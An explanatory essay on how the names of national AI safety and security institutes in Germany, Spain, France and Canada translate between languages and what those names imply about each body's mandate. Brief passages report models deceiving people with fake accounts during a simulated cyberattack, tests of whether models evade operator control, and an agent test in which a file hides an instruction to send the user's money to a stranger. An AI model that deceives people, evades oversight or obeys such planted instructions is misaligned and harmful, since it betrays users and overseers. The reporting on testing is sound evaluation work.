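Some of the proposals use the English word that matches the institute's scope. KIRA used "Security" and focused on national security threats. Bitkom's position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institute* (2026) proposes attaching the institute to the digital ministry and involving the Chancellery, the interior ministry and the defence ministry. The institute would have a route to classified information in the medium term. It would also work closely with the national cybersecurity strategy and avoid duplicating the work of the BSI or the Federal Network Agency. Pralle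 and colleagues report that industry associations think others already handle labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics competently, which resembles the British government's reasoning about bias. The researchers behind DAISI used "Safety" and proposed an institute with a broader scope.

The KI Bundesverband does not fit the pattern at all, since it wrote "Safety" but gave the narrowest purpose of anyone, preparing for cyberattacks. The government's own decision also fits poorly. Pralle and colleagues read the National Security Council's decision as mainly about the effects of advanced models on cybersecurity, yet DPA reported it as the founding of an AI safety institute. With so few cases and such clear exceptions, the label is a poor guide to what its user wanted.

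"Narrow" also has two meanings in this debate that English readers can easily confuse. Bitkom and others wanted the institute to have a narrow function, doing research and giving advice without the power to enforce rules. Its subject could still be broad. Pralle and colleagues describe German proposals that extend beyond cybersecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to loss of control. This is close to what the British institute covers under the name "Security". Someone who supported the entire list could defend using either "Safety" or "Security".

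The institute's function has caused more concern than its name. AI companies may hesitate to show unreleased models to an institute housed in two agencies with enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues give the example of a company that shares information voluntarily, then finds that the Federal Network Agency has used it to ask the European Commission to act. They recommend that the institute pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer. The BSI has said that the institute will not regulate or supervise the market, and why.berlin describes it as a "think and do tank".

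In the second phase, the government wants to expand the institute's subjects and capacity, assess the opportunities of advanced AI for Germany as well as the risks, and pass relevant findings to business and civil society. Officials may have chosen two nouns for the name because they planned this wide mandate, but the division between the BSI and the Federal Network Agency explains the choice at least as well. So does plain translation, as the aerospace centre's institute shows. Without a stated reason, it is unclear which explanation is right.

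The British renaming probably had a small effect on German usage. It made "AI Security Institute" available as a label, which KIRA and Bitkom both used for a body on the British model. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger also named the British institute as the model, DPA reported, but the government did not adopt its English name. *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* was as natural a name in German in 2026 as it would have been in 2024. The American change, to a name with neither "safety" nor "security", had no visible effect on the German labels.

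The institute may have to adopt a full name in its second phase. Pralle and colleagues recommend turning it into a limited company owned by the federal government, partly so that it can pay specialists more than civil service rules allow. A German company needs a registered name, so the founders would have to decide how much of "AI Safety and Security Institute" to include. They could also register "AISI Deutschland" without spelling out the abbreviation.

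## Spain: seguridad, and an agency named for supervision

Like German, Spanish has one everyday noun for both safety and security, *seguridad*. The name of Spain's main public body for AI, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), does not include it. The government created AESIA in August 2023, more than two months before Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, to enforce rules rather than test the most advanced models. Its name is therefore weak evidence of what a Spanish AI safety institute would be called. Translators in other fields have had to separate the two meanings of *seguridad* for decades, and the founders of such an institute could choose from their solutions.

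### One noun and its qualifiers

Like German *sicher*, the Spanish adjective *seguro* comes from Latin *securus*. It means safe, secure or sure. The noun *seguridad* has a similar range. A *cinturón de seguridad* is a seat belt, a *guardia de seguridad* is a security guard, and *seguridad jurídica* is legal certainty.

Spanish does not form compounds as freely as German, so writers usually narrow the meaning of *seguridad* with an adjective or a phrase. *Seguridad vial* is road safety, *seguridad nacional* is national security, and *seguridad ciudadana* is roughly law and order. As in German, convention usually settles which kind of danger such a term means, but some terms remain ambiguous. *Seguridad alimentaria* is the usual Spanish for "food security", but the Agencia Española de Seguridad Alimentaria y Nutrición, which deals with contaminated food, translates it as "food safety".

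Spanish-speaking specialists know about the problem. In *La Necesidad de Instaurar una Cultura de Seguridad en el Uruguay*, an article in a Uruguayan defence journal, Servián (2010) lists terms that people writing about *seguridad* often confuse, such as defence with *seguridad* and danger with risk. Servián adds that the dictionary does not always help, and uses the English words "safety" and "security" to explain the two senses of *seguridad*.

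### The atomic energy agency's two adjectives

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards and security guidance for its member states, has the most carefully documented solution. In a note at the front of the *Glosario de seguridad nuclear tecnológica y física del OIEA* (2022; Spanish edition January 2024), its Spanish translators write that Spanish has one term where English has two, and that the resulting ambiguity cannot be entirely removed. Their section has traditionally dealt with it by adding one of two adjectives.

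- *Seguridad tecnológica*, literally "technological *seguridad*", means safety: proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents, and the mitigation of their consequences.
- *Seguridad física*, literally "physical *seguridad*", means security: preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or unauthorised intentional acts that involve nuclear or other radioactive material, or the facilities and activities connected with it.

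The two terms share a noun in Spanish, so joining them takes fewer words than in English. The glossary's title uses *seguridad* once, followed by both adjectives.

The translators do not always use the adjectives, however. They point out that "safety" in English sometimes means the whole field of nuclear safety, including security. Translating it as *seguridad tecnológica* every time would narrow the meaning of those passages. In the glossary they therefore use plain *seguridad* with very few exceptions and leave readers to infer the sense from context. The entry for "safety" puts the adjective in brackets, as *seguridad (tecnológica)*. Even the institution with the best-developed pair of Spanish terms therefore often uses the ambiguous noun.

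The adjectives are also labels more than descriptions. The glossary's term for information security, which includes computer security, is *seguridad física de la información*, although much of the field has nothing to do with locks or fences. Yet under *protección física* (physical protection), the glossary warns that some people take the term to exclude "non-physical" measures such as computer security. Nuclear specialists learn these conventions, but a newspaper reader seeing *seguridad física* for the first time would probably think of guards and gates.

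The IAEA states that there is no precise distinction between safety (*seguridad tecnológica*) and security (*seguridad física*). Security concerns deliberate human acts that could do harm, while safety concerns the harmful effects of radiation, whatever the cause. If an intruder disables a reactor's cooling system and radiation escapes, the break-in is a matter of *seguridad física*, but the escape of radiation is also a matter of *seguridad tecnológica*. The agency's safety principles include malicious acts among the "incidents" they cover. Similarly, a criminal's use of a chatbot to help make a biological weapon falls under both "safety" and "security" in English.

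The agency does not expect everyone to adopt its terms. It tells people who draft national laws that usage may differ elsewhere, and acknowledges that some of its terms, especially in security, still conflict with one another.

### Shipping: a different noun

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes safety from security in its Spanish texts by using *seguridad marítima* for maritime safety and *protección marítima* for maritime security. The convention on the safety of life at sea is the *Convenio Internacional para la Seguridad de la Vida Humana en el Mar*. The code that governments adopted in 2002 to protect ships and ports from attack is the *Código Internacional para la Protección de los Buques y de las Instalaciones Portuarias*.

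Under this system a Spanish reader can tell the two subjects apart without knowing any special adjectives. But *protección* is the ordinary word for any kind of protection, including protection from radiation, which nuclear specialists call *protección radiológica* and class with safety. The shipping terms would therefore cause confusion at a nuclear plant, and a ship's crew would find the nuclear terms odd. Spanish can express the difference between safety and security, but it has no pair of words that works in every field. French has two nouns, but its nuclear and aviation specialists also disagree about how to use them.

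### The test sentence in Spanish

In everyday Spanish, "The AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute" becomes *El Instituto de Seguridad de la IA es ahora el Instituto de Seguridad de la IA*. As in German, the two names are identical. The nuclear and shipping conventions would each distinguish them, but each has drawbacks.

| Convention | Old British name | New British name | Drawback |
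| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday Spanish | Instituto de Seguridad de la IA | Instituto de Seguridad de la IA | The change disappears |
| Nuclear | Instituto de Seguridad Tecnológica de la IA | Instituto de Seguridad Física de la IA | The new name suggests guards at a data centre |
| Shipping | Instituto de Seguridad de la IA | Instituto de Protección de la IA | The new name suggests that AI is what needs protecting |

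The Spanish news agency EFE used the everyday version eighteen months after the renaming. Público's *Reino Unido alerta de que los modelos de OpenAI y Anthropic muestran* (2026), an EFE report of 5 August on British tests of AI models, calls the institute the "Instituto de Seguridad de la IA", which could translate either the old English name or the new one. The ambiguity hardly matters for the story, in which models created fake accounts to try to deceive people during a simulated cyberattack. An English-speaking specialist might class the deception as a safety problem and the cyberattack as a security problem, but *seguridad* covers both.

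The loss is greater in a text about the renaming itself. In its press release of February 2025, DSIT (2025), the British technology department, called the change a "reset" for the institute. In a literal Spanish version, the institute's old and new names would be the same. The AI Security Institute also writes on its home page that governments must help to ensure that advanced AI is "safe, secure and beneficial", which word for word in Spanish is *segura, segura y beneficiosa*.

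### How AESIA got its name

Spain chose its AI agency's name before creating the agency, and has kept it. According to the founding decree, *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, the budget law of December 2021 already provided for an "Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial". A law on start-up companies repeated this a year later. The government approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023, and Article 1 sets both the name and the abbreviation AESIA. Many writers put *la* before *Inteligencia Artificial*, but the official name does not include it.

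Spain chose the name nearly two years before Britain opened the first AI safety institute, and more than three years before Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute, which rules out British influence on the choice. The gazette's consolidated text records no amendments to the decree, and the Spanish government still used the original name in 2026.

In the decree's preamble, the government explained why Spain needed an agency but not why it chose the name. The draft of the EU's AI Act would require each member state to choose an *autoridad nacional de supervisión*, a national supervisory authority, and Spain wanted to be ready. The word *supervisión* appears in both the draft's term and the agency's name, so the draft is a likely source. But this inference rests on a resemblance between two texts, and the preamble doesn't mention any other names that officials might have considered.

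Nothing in the decree suggests that its drafters avoided *seguridad* because it is ambiguous or because it does not suit a body that enforces rules. The second reason is also less plausible because the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear, which regulates nuclear plants, and the Agencia Estatal de Seguridad Aérea, which regulates civil aviation, both have *seguridad* in their names.

The word does appear in the decree's text, with at least three meanings. The preamble refers to greater *seguridad jurídica*, or legal certainty, for the agency. Article 4 mentions the inspectorate for labour and *Seguridad Social*, the social security system. The same article requires the agency to pay special attention to AI systems that may pose significant risks to health, *seguridad*, equal treatment and other fundamental rights. "Safety" is the natural translation in that list, but the Spanish word covers both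 "safety" and "security", so an English translator has to choose.

### Several English names, none with "safety" or "security"

The statute does not set an English name, and Spanish official websites use several. On its home page in December 2026, AESIA calls itself the "Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence" and, further down, "the Spanish AI Agency". The government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), uses the longer name. An AESIA news item from August 2025 uses "Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency" (AESIA, 2025). La Moncloa (2026), the website of the prime minister's office, uses "Artificial Intelligence Oversight Agency".

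This variety matters less than the German inconsistency between "safety" and "security", because "supervision" and "oversight" both describe what AESIA does, and readers are unlikely to think they refer to different mandates.

When AESIA describes its aims in English, it has to choose between "safe" and "secure". In Spanish, its *Información Institucional* gives the agency's purpose as guaranteeing a use of AI that is *seguro y ético*. The English home page has "ethical and safe" and repeats "safe" or "safely" throughout, but never uses "secure" or "security". "Safe" is the better fit for an agency concerned mainly with people's rights and well-being.

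### Supervising and testing

AESIA's statute gives it the power to inspect AI systems, check that they comply with the law and impose penalties. The agency also advises companies and public bodies, trains people and promotes voluntary certification. Its aims include reducing risks to privacy and equal treatment, particularly of women and men, and it is supposed to help identify discriminatory bias. Other authorities keep their powers over medicines, medical devices and working conditions.

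A testing institute such as Britain's, by contrast, may ask a company for access to a new model before its release, test whether the model can help with a cyberattack or evade its operators' control, and report what it finds. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading developers, an arrangement they think has come under threat.

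A supervisor checks whether someone has met a legal duty. If a company sells software that sorts job applications, AESIA checks whether the software meets the rules for that use, and it can punish a company that breaks them. It can do this without discovering a new kind of danger. A testing institute can find a danger that no law mentions yet, but it cannot order anyone to remove it. Each body may therefore miss problems that the other would catch.

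The word "testing" can hide this difference, because AESIA also has a department for test infrastructure. The decree describes *entornos de prueba*, test environments in which developers can adapt innovative systems to existing law. The main question in these environments is how a product can comply, while the British institute's tests are meant to show what a model can do.

AESIA also covers different subjects from the British institute, whose government removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit in 2025. In April 2026 AESIA launched an expert forum, the *Laboratorio de Ideas*, whose roughly thirty members were to consider AI in relation to women, children, disinformation and work, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026). The two bodies are a little closer on defence, because AESIA's statute provides for permanent cooperation with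 the defence ministry's AI offices, though only in an additional provision at the end of the decree.

AESIA's nearest German counterpart is thus the Federal Network Agency in its role as enforcer of the AI Act, not AISI Deutschland. Unlike Spain, Germany has since used its enforcement agency to help build a testing institute.

### Is there a Spanish or Latin American institute?

Spain appears to have taken no such step by late 2026. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) announced that on 26 May the government approved, for submission to parliament, a bill on the "good use and governance" of AI that adapts Spanish law to the AI Act. La Moncloa describes AESIA as the central authority under the bill, alongside other supervisors such as the Bank of Spain for finance and the data protection agency. Neither the bill's title nor the agency's name contains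 the word *seguridad*.

No Latin American state was among the ten founding members of the international network in 2024, and Spain was represented only through the European Union. A government can found or propose an institute without joining the network, so membership is a poor guide to which institutes exist. If a Spanish-speaking government chose the name *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA*, or Brazil chose the Portuguese equivalent with *segurança*, the name could translate either British name.

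## France: sûreté, sécurité and INESIA

The French government announced its AI institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Peter Kyle renamed the British one. German and Spanish have only one everyday noun for safety and security, but French has *sûreté* as well as *sécurité*, so the institute's founders could choose between them. It is hard to say whether *sécurité* in the name means "safety" or "security", because nuclear engineers, airport staff and computer scientists in France distinguish between the two French nouns in different ways.

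### Two nouns from one Latin word

*Sûreté* and *sécurité* both come from Latin *securitas*, as does English "security". *Sûreté* developed from it in ordinary speech over many centuries, and scholars later took *sécurité* directly from written Latin. The French relative of "safety" is the adjective *sauf*, as in *sain et sauf* (safe and sound), but the word is not used in AI policy. The history of the two nouns does not determine which one refers to accidents and which to attacks, so specialists in each field decided for themselves.

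In everyday French, *sécurité* is by far the more common noun, and it means both safety and security. A seat belt is a *ceinture de sécurité*, road safety is *sécurité routière*, and national security is *sécurité nationale*. *Sûreté* sounds more official. The 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man lists it among the natural rights, where it means a person's protection from arbitrary power. Until 1966, France also had a police force called the Sûreté nationale.

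Among the adjectives, by contrast, the everyday word for "safe" and "sure" is *sûr*, which belongs with *sûreté*. The adjectives closest to *sécurité* are less useful, since *sécurisé* means "secured" and *sécuritaire*, in France, usually describes law-and-order politics. Writers will therefore probably translate "safe AI" as *IA sûre*, but they can easily translate the noun in "AI safety" as *sécurité*.

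### Nuclear plants, airports and computers

French nuclear law has the most explicit definitions. Parliament put them in the first article of *Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006* (2006), and they are now in Article L591-1 of the Environmental Code. Quéniart (2017), in *Nuclear safety and safety analysis of a nuclear facility*, translates the beginning of the definition of *sûreté nucléaire* as "the set of technical and organizational measures" for the design, construction, shutdown and decommissioning of nuclear installations. These measures are meant to prevent accidents or limit their effects.

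*Sécurité nucléaire* is the wider term, and according to the Code it "comprend la sûreté nucléaire" (includes nuclear *sûreté*). A fact sheet from Energethique lists its other parts as radiation protection, the prevention of malicious acts, and civil protection after an accident. According to Tarride (2018), *sécurité* concerns every risk from the use of nuclear energy, including sabotage, while *sûreté* concerns only the risk that a plant's operation will release radioactive material.

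This can mislead translators. The 2006 law guarantees the public reliable and accessible information about *sécurité nucléaire*. In English, a right to information about "nuclear security" would sound like a right to know how guards protect a reactor from saboteurs, but the French right also covers leaks and radiation doses. In the IAEA's French texts, *sécurité nucléaire* means only protection from malicious acts, so a French nuclear official may use the term in a broad sense at home and a narrow one at the agency in Vienna.

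In 2024 Parliament changed the definition of *sûreté* again. The compromise text in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation de la gouvernance de la sûreté* adds the more general aim of protecting human health. The resulting act, *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (2024), also set up the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection. The regulator's name includes two of the four parts of *sécurité nucléaire*, but not the prevention of malicious acts.

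Aviation specialists use the nouns almost in reverse. For them, *sûreté* means protection from deliberate attack and *sécurité* means protection from accidents. At a French airport, the officers who search bags for weapons carry out a *contrôle de sûreté*. On board, the cabin crew explain seat belts and emergency exits in the *consignes de sécurité*. The state bureau that investigates crashes also has *sécurité* in its full name. The shipping industry uses the nouns the same way. The international code for protecting ships and ports from attack has *sûreté* in its French title and *protección* in its Spanish title.

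Computer scientists use the two words in a third way. *Sûreté de fonctionnement*, roughly "sureness of operation", is their term for dependability, or whether people can justifiably rely on a system to do its job. *Sécurité informatique* is computer security. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is the Agence nationale de la *sécurité* des systèmes d'information. Clusif, a French association for information security, uses the same phrase for AI in its *Modèle de Politique de Sécurité des Systèmes d’Information (PSSI) pour l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025).

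| Field | *Sûreté* | *Sécurité* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear law | Prevention of accidents at nuclear installations | The whole field, including *sûreté* and protection from malicious acts |
| Aviation and shipping | Protection from deliberate attack | Prevention of accidents |
| Computing | Dependability (*sûreté de fonctionnement*) | Protection from attack (*sécurité informatique*) |
| Everyday French | Rare, mostly official or legal | Both safety and security |

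Jean-Claude Laprie, a computer scientist in Toulouse who shaped much of the vocabulary of dependability, also distinguished safety from security without using *sûreté*. He split *sécurité* into *sécurité-innocuité* (harmlessness) for safety and *sécurité-immunité* (immunity) for security. The two compounds resemble the IAEA's pair of Spanish adjectives and describe the concepts better, but few people outside the field know them.

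### Translating "AI safety" before 2025

French writers on AI could borrow terms from any of these fields, and they chose different ones. The Institut Montaigne, a think tank in Paris, first used the adjective *sûre*, in its April 2023 recommendations, *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance*. Apart from *Investir*, the title matches the English phrase "safe and trustworthy AI" almost word for word.

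The think tank Institut Montaigne used the matching noun in a later note, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, writing that Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA" at the end of 2023. Nuclear engineers also use *sûreté* for safety, and the word suits people who think of AI as a hazardous technology that needs careful operators. An airport official, however, would take the same name to mean an institute for stopping attackers.

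The think tank did not want France to copy the name. It called for an authority to assess the performance and risks of the most advanced AI, beginning with a *Centre d'évaluation de l'IA* in 2024. The name of the French institute, which appeared a year later, includes *évaluation* but not the think tank's term *sûreté*.

Others working on the same risks preferred *sécurité*. Researchers and campaigners founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a non-profit, in Paris in 2024. Its English name is the French Center for AI Safety. Its staff concentrate on the dangers of advanced AI, including loss of human control, so they evidently did not think *sécurité* limited them to hackers and criminals. By the end of 2024, two well-informed French organisations were therefore translating "AI safety" with different nouns.

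The English version of an agreement between two future members of INESIA also uses "security", the equivalent of *sécurité*. Inria, the national computing research institute, and LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, signed the agreement, on testing general-purpose AI models, in May 2024. One of its aims was "the identification of security risks" (LNE, 2024), which it does not limit to attacks.

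Some writers avoided the problem by leaving the term in English. Club Cyber de l'AEGE's *Bulletin de veille cyber* (2025), a French cybersecurity newsletter, reports INESIA's launch using the institute's full name, which includes *sécurité*, and then mentions "l'AI Safety Institute du Royaume-Uni". A reader could not tell from this whether the two institutes work on the same subject.

### The test sentence in French

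"The AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute" has at least four literal French versions, and they disagree about what happened.

| Usage | French version | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday | L'Institut de sécurité de l'IA est maintenant l'Institut de sécurité de l'IA | Nothing has changed |
| Nuclear law | L'Institut de sûreté de l'IA est maintenant l'Institut de sécurité de l'IA | The institute has taken on more subjects |
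| Aviation | L'Institut de sécurité de l'IA est maintenant l'Institut de sûreté de l'IA | The institute has moved from accidents to attacks |
| Computing | L'Institut de sûreté de fonctionnement de l'IA est maintenant l'Institut de sécurité informatique de l'IA | The institute has moved from reliability to hackers |

The nuclear and aviation versions use *sûreté* and *sécurité* in opposite senses. The aviation version comes closest to the distinction engineers make in English, but it would confuse anyone who had learned from the Institut Montaigne to call the original British body an *Institut de Sûreté de l'IA*, because the sentence ends with the name they know as the old one.

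The nuclear version, by contrast, is easy to read but inaccurate. The British institute gave up its work on bias as well as adding protection from malicious acts, but this version suggests that it made only the addition and kept all its work on accidents. Both terms in the computing version are too narrow, since the institute's subjects have always gone beyond reliability and computers. Laprie's compounds would express the contrast accurately, but most newspaper readers would have to look up the name.

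French can therefore show the change in more ways than German or Spanish can, but a French speaker still has to know which field's terminology the translator was using.

### Four members and no new body

INESIA is a partnership of existing organisations and has no legal personality. The government steers it through the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise in the economics ministry. InDiplomacy, an international affairs magazine, reported that Clara Chappaz, then AI minister, announced the institute as a way to understand AI models and so "build trust".

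The four members bring different kinds of expertise.

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, protects the state's computer systems and advises others on protecting theirs.
- Inria carries out research in computer science.
- LNE tests products and measuring instruments. LNE (2025) puts its own experience at more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in areas such as language processing and robotics.
- PEReN, a unit of digital specialists in the economics ministry, helps regulators to examine online platforms.

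Germany later built AISI Deutschland from existing agencies too, but German officials divided the work using the English words "security" and "safety". The French founders announced no such division. ANSSI would be the natural choice for protection from attack and LNE for reliability, but the single word *sécurité* covers the work of both.

The government presented the new institute mainly as a source of public confidence. In a dossier for its committee on AI, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), it linked INESIA to creating *confiance* (trust) and called the institute "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe). Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier, so the claim can be true only if "Europe" means the European Union.

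### Which English name is official?

None of the English names in use for INESIA has clear official status. The French government created INESIA without forming a new legal body, so no statute fixes its name, and its members translated the name for themselves. The Spanish agency, AESIA, has a statute that fixes its Spanish name.

LNE calls INESIA the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security". Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an English version of an interview with two of its researchers, uses "National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI". The Singapore government uses LNE's version in *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025), SCAI's conference biography of LNE's head of AI evaluation. The two versions differ only in word order, and both contain "Security".

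People outside the institute use the noun less consistently. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), an article by the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, first describes INESIA as an institute "for the assessment of the security of artificial intelligence", which limits the assessment to security. A few paragraphs later, it describes INESIA as an institute for "the evaluation and safety of AI". *The AI Race* (De Giovanni, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the Paris summit, uses "AI security" in the introduction and "AI safety institute" in the next heading.

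| Source | Date | English name or description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LNE | 10 February 2025 | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security |
| Campus France | 10 February 2025 | Several descriptions, with both "safety" and "security" |
| Inria | March 2025 | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI |
| De Giovanni | 30 March 2025 | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence, also "AI safety institute" |
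| SCAI | 26 April 2025 | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security |

LNE's version is the best candidate for a standard English name because a member uses it, a foreign government has adopted it, and the British institute's 2026 list of network members contains the same two nouns. In technical reports, the network's members often write "France AISI", where the S could stand for "safety" or "security".

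The French abbreviation is just as flexible. An Institut national pour l'évaluation et la *sûreté* de l'intelligence artificielle would also have been INESIA.

### Safety, security or both?

The founding announcement supports both meanings. According to Campus France, which quotes the economics ministry, the institute was to guarantee "national security in this field". This was plainly a serious aim, since the SGDSN was in charge and ANSSI was a member. But the ministry also wanted tools to guarantee the *sécurité* of AI in sensitive sectors such as medicine, education, industry and information. Here the word can also mean safety, because an AI system that recommends the wrong dose of a drug endangers the patient even if no one has attacked the system.

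The ministry also traced the institute back to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which called for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", and said that France could now take a full part in what was then called the international network of AI safety institutes. In English, LNE writes that the network promotes "safety, inclusivity and trust", while Campus France writes "security, inclusiveness and trust". The French original very probably had *sécurité*, which one translator recognised as the network's word "safety" and the other translated as "security", the English word that looks most like it.

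Official translators tended to do the same. On 10 February 2025, the French government's *France 2030 : découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* reported on a ranking of AI systems by *sécurité*, which the government's English version translates as "the security of AI systems". The ranking is for decision-makers in high-risk environments, who presumably also want to know whether a system will fail without being attacked. The word "security" in French institutions' English is therefore not good evidence that they had attackers in mind.

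LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Reliability is close to what French engineers mean by *sûreté de fonctionnement*. Securing models sounds more like ANSSI's work. Supporting regulation can involve either, as well as subjects such as transparency that English speakers would not put under "safety" or "security".

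In the interview, Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, described INESIA as France's contribution to the network of AI safety institutes but saw "a major difference" in that it "does not address only the security challenges of AI". It would also work within the EU's AI Act and develop tests for all the duties in Articles 8 to 15, including robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. These duties apply to many ordinary AI systems as well as to the most advanced models. Since Le Voyer was comparing INESIA with institutes that had "Safety" in their names, "security challenges" probably means what an English speaker would call AI safety.

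Chappaz used the noun more narrowly before the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale in 2025, when the minister spoke of responding to the threat and strengthening "notre sécurité" in cyber matters and AI. As in German, the meaning depends largely on the audience, and a defence committee would not have taken the word to refer to a faulty medical program.

### What INESIA's members have done

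INESIA's members had their first results within days of the launch, and these covered very different subjects. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, which they presented on 7 February 2025, describes how attackers can exploit AI systems and how organisations can reduce the risk. According to ANSSI, which led the work, 19 foreign partners and five French institutions signed it, including Inria, LNE and PEReN. All four members of INESIA thus supported a paper on security in the strict English sense.

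At about the same time, Inria and LNE were preparing a public ranking of language models' performance in French, with the company Hugging Face and others. Inria's interview presents this as work through INESIA. One test uses questions from the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving examination. A model's failure on such a test poses little danger, so the project belongs under *évaluation* and hardly under *sécurité* in any sense.

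Both meanings of *sécurité* appear in a test of AI agents that the international network published in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined these agents, which are models that can use tools such as e-mail or a web browser to carry out tasks. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and another covered cybersecurity. France helped with the work in French and ran some variations of its own. Contributors included Delaborde of LNE.

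The fraud and leaks part included three kinds of situation. In one, a user asks the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In another, the user's request is harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction from someone else, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. An engineer would class both as security. France contributed 13 fraud tasks from AgentDojo, a collection built for studying such hidden instructions.

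The remaining situation has no attacker, so it is a matter of safety. A user asks the agent to post some messages from a file, and one of them contains a password. A careless agent publishes the password instead of leaving it out or asking the user what to do. Seah and colleagues put all three situations under "agentic safety" and also counted an agent's refusal of a harmless task as a failure. French participants could have called the whole exercise *sécurité* without saying which part they meant.

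In 2026 the members mostly published and planned work under their own names. ANSSI faced strong demand to examine products containing AI, and in August it invited tenders for an outside review of its planned method for future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). In September Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme to assess the "sécurité" and "fiabilité" (reliability) of increasingly complex AI systems.

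The Inria programme is probably part of INESIA's original plan. Le Voyer said in early 2025 that one of the institute's tasks was to build up a research programme led by Inria. The programme's subtitle also repeats the two main nouns of INESIA's name, "l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle". However, LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, credits only Inria and the state investment plan France 2030. The pairing with *fiabilité* might suggest that *sécurité* excludes ordinary malfunctions, but it could equally reflect the habit, common in official French and English, of listing two overlapping qualities.

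The best English equivalent of *sécurité* in INESIA's name is therefore "safety and security", as in the German institute's long English name. The members use "security" alone, but that leaves out the work on reliability. "Safety" alone would leave out most of what ANSSI does. The language ranking and the help for regulators are not covered by "safety and security" and fall under *évaluation*, the other half of the name.

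France has another public body for AI besides INESIA, called Ariane, the Autorité de Référence de l'Intelligence Artificielle et du Numérique de l'État. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* reports that a decree created Ariane in 2026 and that it took over from the government's digital directorate. Ariane guides how public institutions use AI and digital systems, and its name contains neither *sûreté* nor *sécurité*.

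### What the dates leave open

The French government could not have been imitating Kyle's announcement, because INESIA already had its name two weeks earlier. The English name also came first, since LNE was using "Evaluation and Security" by 10 February, four days before the British change. For those four days, a French body with "Security" in its English name was in the same network as the British and American institutes, which still had "Safety" in theirs.

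The dates do not show that the two governments chose independently. Both belonged to the network, and British and French officials were in contact over the Paris summit that February, so the French may have heard about the British plans before the public did. The French choice may instead have influenced the British one, since Kyle announced the new name only days after the summit. No public statement by either government supports either account.

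A simpler explanation is that the founders chose *sécurité* because it was already familiar. It is the everyday French word for both safety and security. The SGDSN and ANSSI both have it in their full names, and Inria and LNE had agreed in May 2024 to look for "security risks". *Sûreté* would have made many readers think of nuclear power stations. The founders gave no reason for their choice, and they may never have discussed it.

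The two institutes' tasks are also evidence against a common plan. While the British institute was dropping bias, INESIA's members had just taken on the AI Act's wider list of duties under a name that included *sécurité*, and Le Voyer mentioned bias as a subject for joint tests with other countries. A French reader who learned in February 2025 that Britain now had an institute for *sécurité* could reasonably have thought that the British were following France's example.

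## Canada and the European Union: one name or text in several official languages

English and French have equal status in Canada's federal institutions, so the government had to give its AI institute an official name in each. The European Union (EU) publishes its laws in 24 official languages. German, Spanish and French officials could choose a name in their national language and leave the English version to press officers, but Canadian and EU translators have to match the terms across languages from the start.

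### Canada's two names

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. The English press release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024), shortens the name to CAISI. The French release of the same day, from the ministry that houses the institute, calls it the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, or ICSIA (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, 2024). "Safety" in the English name thus corresponds to *sécurité*, the everyday French noun for both safety and security.

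The institute started with C$50 million over five years. The government cited disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as reasons for founding it, and all three involve people who intend harm. An engineer would class much of this as security. The institute's job was therefore wider than the strict meaning of "Safety" in its English name suggests, as was the British institute's under its first name.

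Neither Canadian name has changed. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing note for ministers, still used "Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" in September 2025, three months after the American institute was renamed. In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised in a new national strategy to expand the institute under the same name, and Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports C$50 million in funding for the expansion. In July 2026 the institute's page, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, carried the name and gave an e-mail address beginning with both abbreviations, CAISI-ICSIA.

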